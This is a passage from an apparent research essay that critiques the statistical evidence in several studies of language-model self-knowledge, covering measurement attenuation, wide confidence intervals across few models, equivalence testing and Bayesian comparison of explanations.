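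$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_xR_y}$$

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. This effect, called attenuation, is a fair reason not to dismiss a weak correlation.

The MIRROR gap seems noisy. Wang remeasured it in five models, using 200 questions and a setting that adds randomness to the answers. Gemma 3 27B's gap fell from 0.150 to 0.002, while Kimi K2's rose slightly, from 0.191 to 0.215. The old and new gaps correlate at about 0.29, but five models are far too few to estimate reliability usefully.

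Better measurement would not necessarily turn a weak correlation into a strong one. Cacioli estimates the reliability of the Monitoring Battery at 0.68 by comparing one half of its tasks with the other. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.17 between withdrawing wrong answers and answering directly on the task where hints are available. If the first measure has a reliability of 0.68 and the second has no error, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation only to 0.21. The interval, originally −0.29 to +0.57, widens to −0.35 to +0.69, so the corrected estimate is no more certain.

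In a small study, noise also scatters estimates in both directions. A few will be too large by chance, and those are the most likely to be significant. So the noise in MIRROR's measures doesn't mean that the true no-tool correlation must be stronger than −0.332.

### Weak trends in other studies

Other studies of self-knowledge have the same problems, often with fewer observations. The table gives five correlations across models and one difference between two groups of models. Where I have marked a correlation's interval as recalculated, I assumed that the models are independent.

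| Trend | Estimate | 95% interval | Source of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing errors and answering directly, 20 models (Cacioli) | 0.17 | −0.29 to +0.57 | Reported |
| The same, using ranks | −0.14 | −0.55 to +0.32 | Recalculated |
| Accuracy and withdrawing errors, 20 models (Cacioli) | 0.16 | −0.30 to +0.56 | Recalculated |
| Self-report in frontier models minus smaller ones (Blandfort and Pawar) | +0.02 | −0.12 to +0.17 | Reported |
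| Capability and accuracy of self-report, 12 entries (Blandfort and Pawar) | 0.48 | −0.13 to +0.83 | Recalculated |
| The same, with the exact questions shown | 0.04 | −0.55 to +0.60 | Recalculated |

Cacioli uses the 0.17 to support the separation of monitoring from regulation in advance, but acknowledges that this evidence is weak. With 20 models, the study had power of 0.62 to detect a correlation of 0.5 and only 0.25 to detect one of 0.3.

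If the two abilities went together, the correlation should be negative, because a model that always answers directly isn't regulating its approach. The interval around the ordinary correlation of 0.17 goes no lower than −0.29, which would count against a strong link. But the rank correlation is −0.14, and its interval extends to −0.55, so a strong link is still possible. Since the two coefficients have opposite signs, a few extreme models may be driving the ordinary correlation. DeepSeek R1 is a likely candidate, since it declined nearly every question on the task with hints. Cacioli leaves R1 out of the model rankings but includes it in the correlation, which covers all 20 models.

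The interval around the correlation of 0.16 makes it unlikely that more accurate models are much worse at withdrawing their errors. A correlation of 0.5 would also fit the data, so the result doesn't establish that accuracy and withdrawing errors are independent.

The steady trends with size in two of Cacioli's three model families are even weaker evidence, since each family has only three models. Three numbers in random order rise or fall steadily one time in three, so at least two of three families would show such a trend by chance about a quarter of the time. Each model answered each question only once, so nobody knows how much these values would change in a second run.

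Ackerman found that newer models were better at delegating the questions they would get wrong. The trend was significant on three of the four question sets and fell just short of significance on the multiple-choice version of the factual questions. That near miss is no reason to think the trend is absent there. If the trend were real on all four sets and each test independently had an 80% chance of detecting it, at least one test would still miss it 59% of the time. The three significant results aren't independent confirmations, though, because they come from the same 17 models and the sets share many of their questions.

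Ackerman's interpretation of the trend is also less precise than the statistics. The chart orders the models roughly by overall capability, but the text describes the slope as an effect of recency. Newer models are usually more capable, so the slope can't distinguish an effect of recency from an effect of capability. The paper's wording also changes with small differences in p-values. It reports no significant difference between answer formats at p = 0.08, but a trend at p = 0.0574 when it compares the Delegate Game with the simpler Pass Game.

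Blandfort and Pawar compared how well three frontier models and six smaller ones predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation. The frontier models' correlations were only 0.02 higher. Blandfort and Pawar used the square root of the reliability as a noise ceiling, the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measured behaviour. This corrects for attenuation from noise in the behaviour but not in the predictions. They excluded cases with a reliability below 0.5, where the ceiling would be under about 0.71.

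On Capability, one of the four evaluations compared, their figures imply a ceiling of about 0.85 on the correlation. The top of the interval for the scale effect, +0.17, is a fifth of that ceiling and about four times the average correlation of 0.04 that models achieved from a description across all the evaluations. So the data are consistent with an improvement that is large relative to what models can do now but small relative to what is possible. The high ceiling shows that there was something to predict, but it doesn't narrow the interval.

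Blandfort and Pawar plotted each model's general capability against the accuracy of its self-reports and found a correlation of 0.48 (p ≈ 0.12). They note that a real trend could plausibly emerge in a larger pool. A correlation of this size would need 18 independent models to be significant. Their pool had 12 entries but only nine sets of weights, because each frontier model counts twice. When models saw the exact questions, the correlation was 0.04, which they describe as essentially no association, but the confidence interval runs from −0.55 to +0.60.

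### Absence of evidence and a bounded null

A non-significant result can mean that a study was too imprecise to find an effect, or that any effect must be small. Only the second is a bounded null, and the p-value alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The autonomous correlation in MIRROR and a correlation of 0.02 from 1,200 points would both have p-values of about 0.49. The MIRROR result is compatible with a correlation as strong as 0.4, while the result from 1,200 points would rule out anything stronger than about 0.08.

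Equivalence testing makes this distinction formal. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. The researcher then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out an effect above the upper margin and one below the lower margin. If both tests are significant at the 2.5% level, the whole 95% confidence interval lies inside the margins, and the researcher can claim that any effect is too small to matter. Unlike an ordinary test, this puts the burden of proof on those who claim there is no difference.

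Blandfort and Pawar set their margin at 0.05 in either direction, one fifth of the correlation that models reached on the development data when they saw the exact questions. They fixed the margin before scoring the test data, and also decided in advance which claim each interval would support.

| 95% interval for the advantage | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|
| Entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 | The two are equivalent |
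| Upper end below +0.05 | Any advantage is smaller than the margin |
| Includes zero, with an upper end of +0.05 or more | No advantage found, but its size is not bounded |

Under these rules, two of the paper's null results support different conclusions. The difference of −0.03 between the self question and the general question has an interval from −0.10 to +0.03. The upper end is below 0.05, so the result limits any advantage from asking about the self, but it doesn't show equivalence because the self question could still be worse by as much as 0.10. The interval for the scale effect extends to +0.17, which is too high to bound the effect by this standard, so the paper calls it a null "rather than evidence of equivalence".

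MIRROR also has a null result, which is easier to bound. Wang's preregistered test found a correlation of −0.044 between the gap and confident failure, with a p-value of 0.557. These figures again imply about 181 points, which gives an interval from −0.19 to +0.10. If the points are independent, this rules out a moderate relationship. But if they come from 16 models, there are about 11 for each, and if half the variation in both measures is between models, the interval widens to between −0.32 and +0.24.

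Small studies can rarely establish that a correlation is negligible. A study needs about 385 independent points for its 95% interval to fit within ±0.1, even if its estimate is exactly zero. None of the comparisons across models comes close to that number, and there may not be that many unrelated language models to test. Researchers can get more precision by analysing individual questions within each model, if they account for the questions that models share.

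### When both explanations predict the result

If someone repeated the no-tool comparison with 1,000 independent points and again found a correlation of about −0.33, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.38 to −0.27. That would leave little doubt that the correlation is real, even after correcting for multiple tests, but its cause could be as uncertain as before.

The reason follows from Bayes' rule. For two explanations A and B,

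$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid A)}{P(\text{data}\mid B)}$$

Self-knowledge could produce a negative correlation if models that know their limits hedge appropriately and answer consistently under both prompts. Preference training could also produce one if ratings taught some models to give short, confident answers and that habit tends to accompany a large gap. If a clear negative correlation has a 90% chance under each explanation, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding one doesn't change the odds between them. The 2.9 to 1 odds from the Sellke-Bayarri-Berger bound don't help distinguish the explanations either, because they compare a correlation with no correlation, whatever its cause.

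A less certain result can be more useful if the explanations give it different probabilities. Suppose a pretrained model has a 90% chance of already skipping the questions it would get wrong if the self-knowledge explanation is true, but only a 30% chance if the preference training explanation is true. Finding that it does skip them would triple the odds of self-knowledge relative to preference training. But if the chance is also 90% under general difficulty knowledge, the finding would not change the odds between that explanation and self-knowledge.
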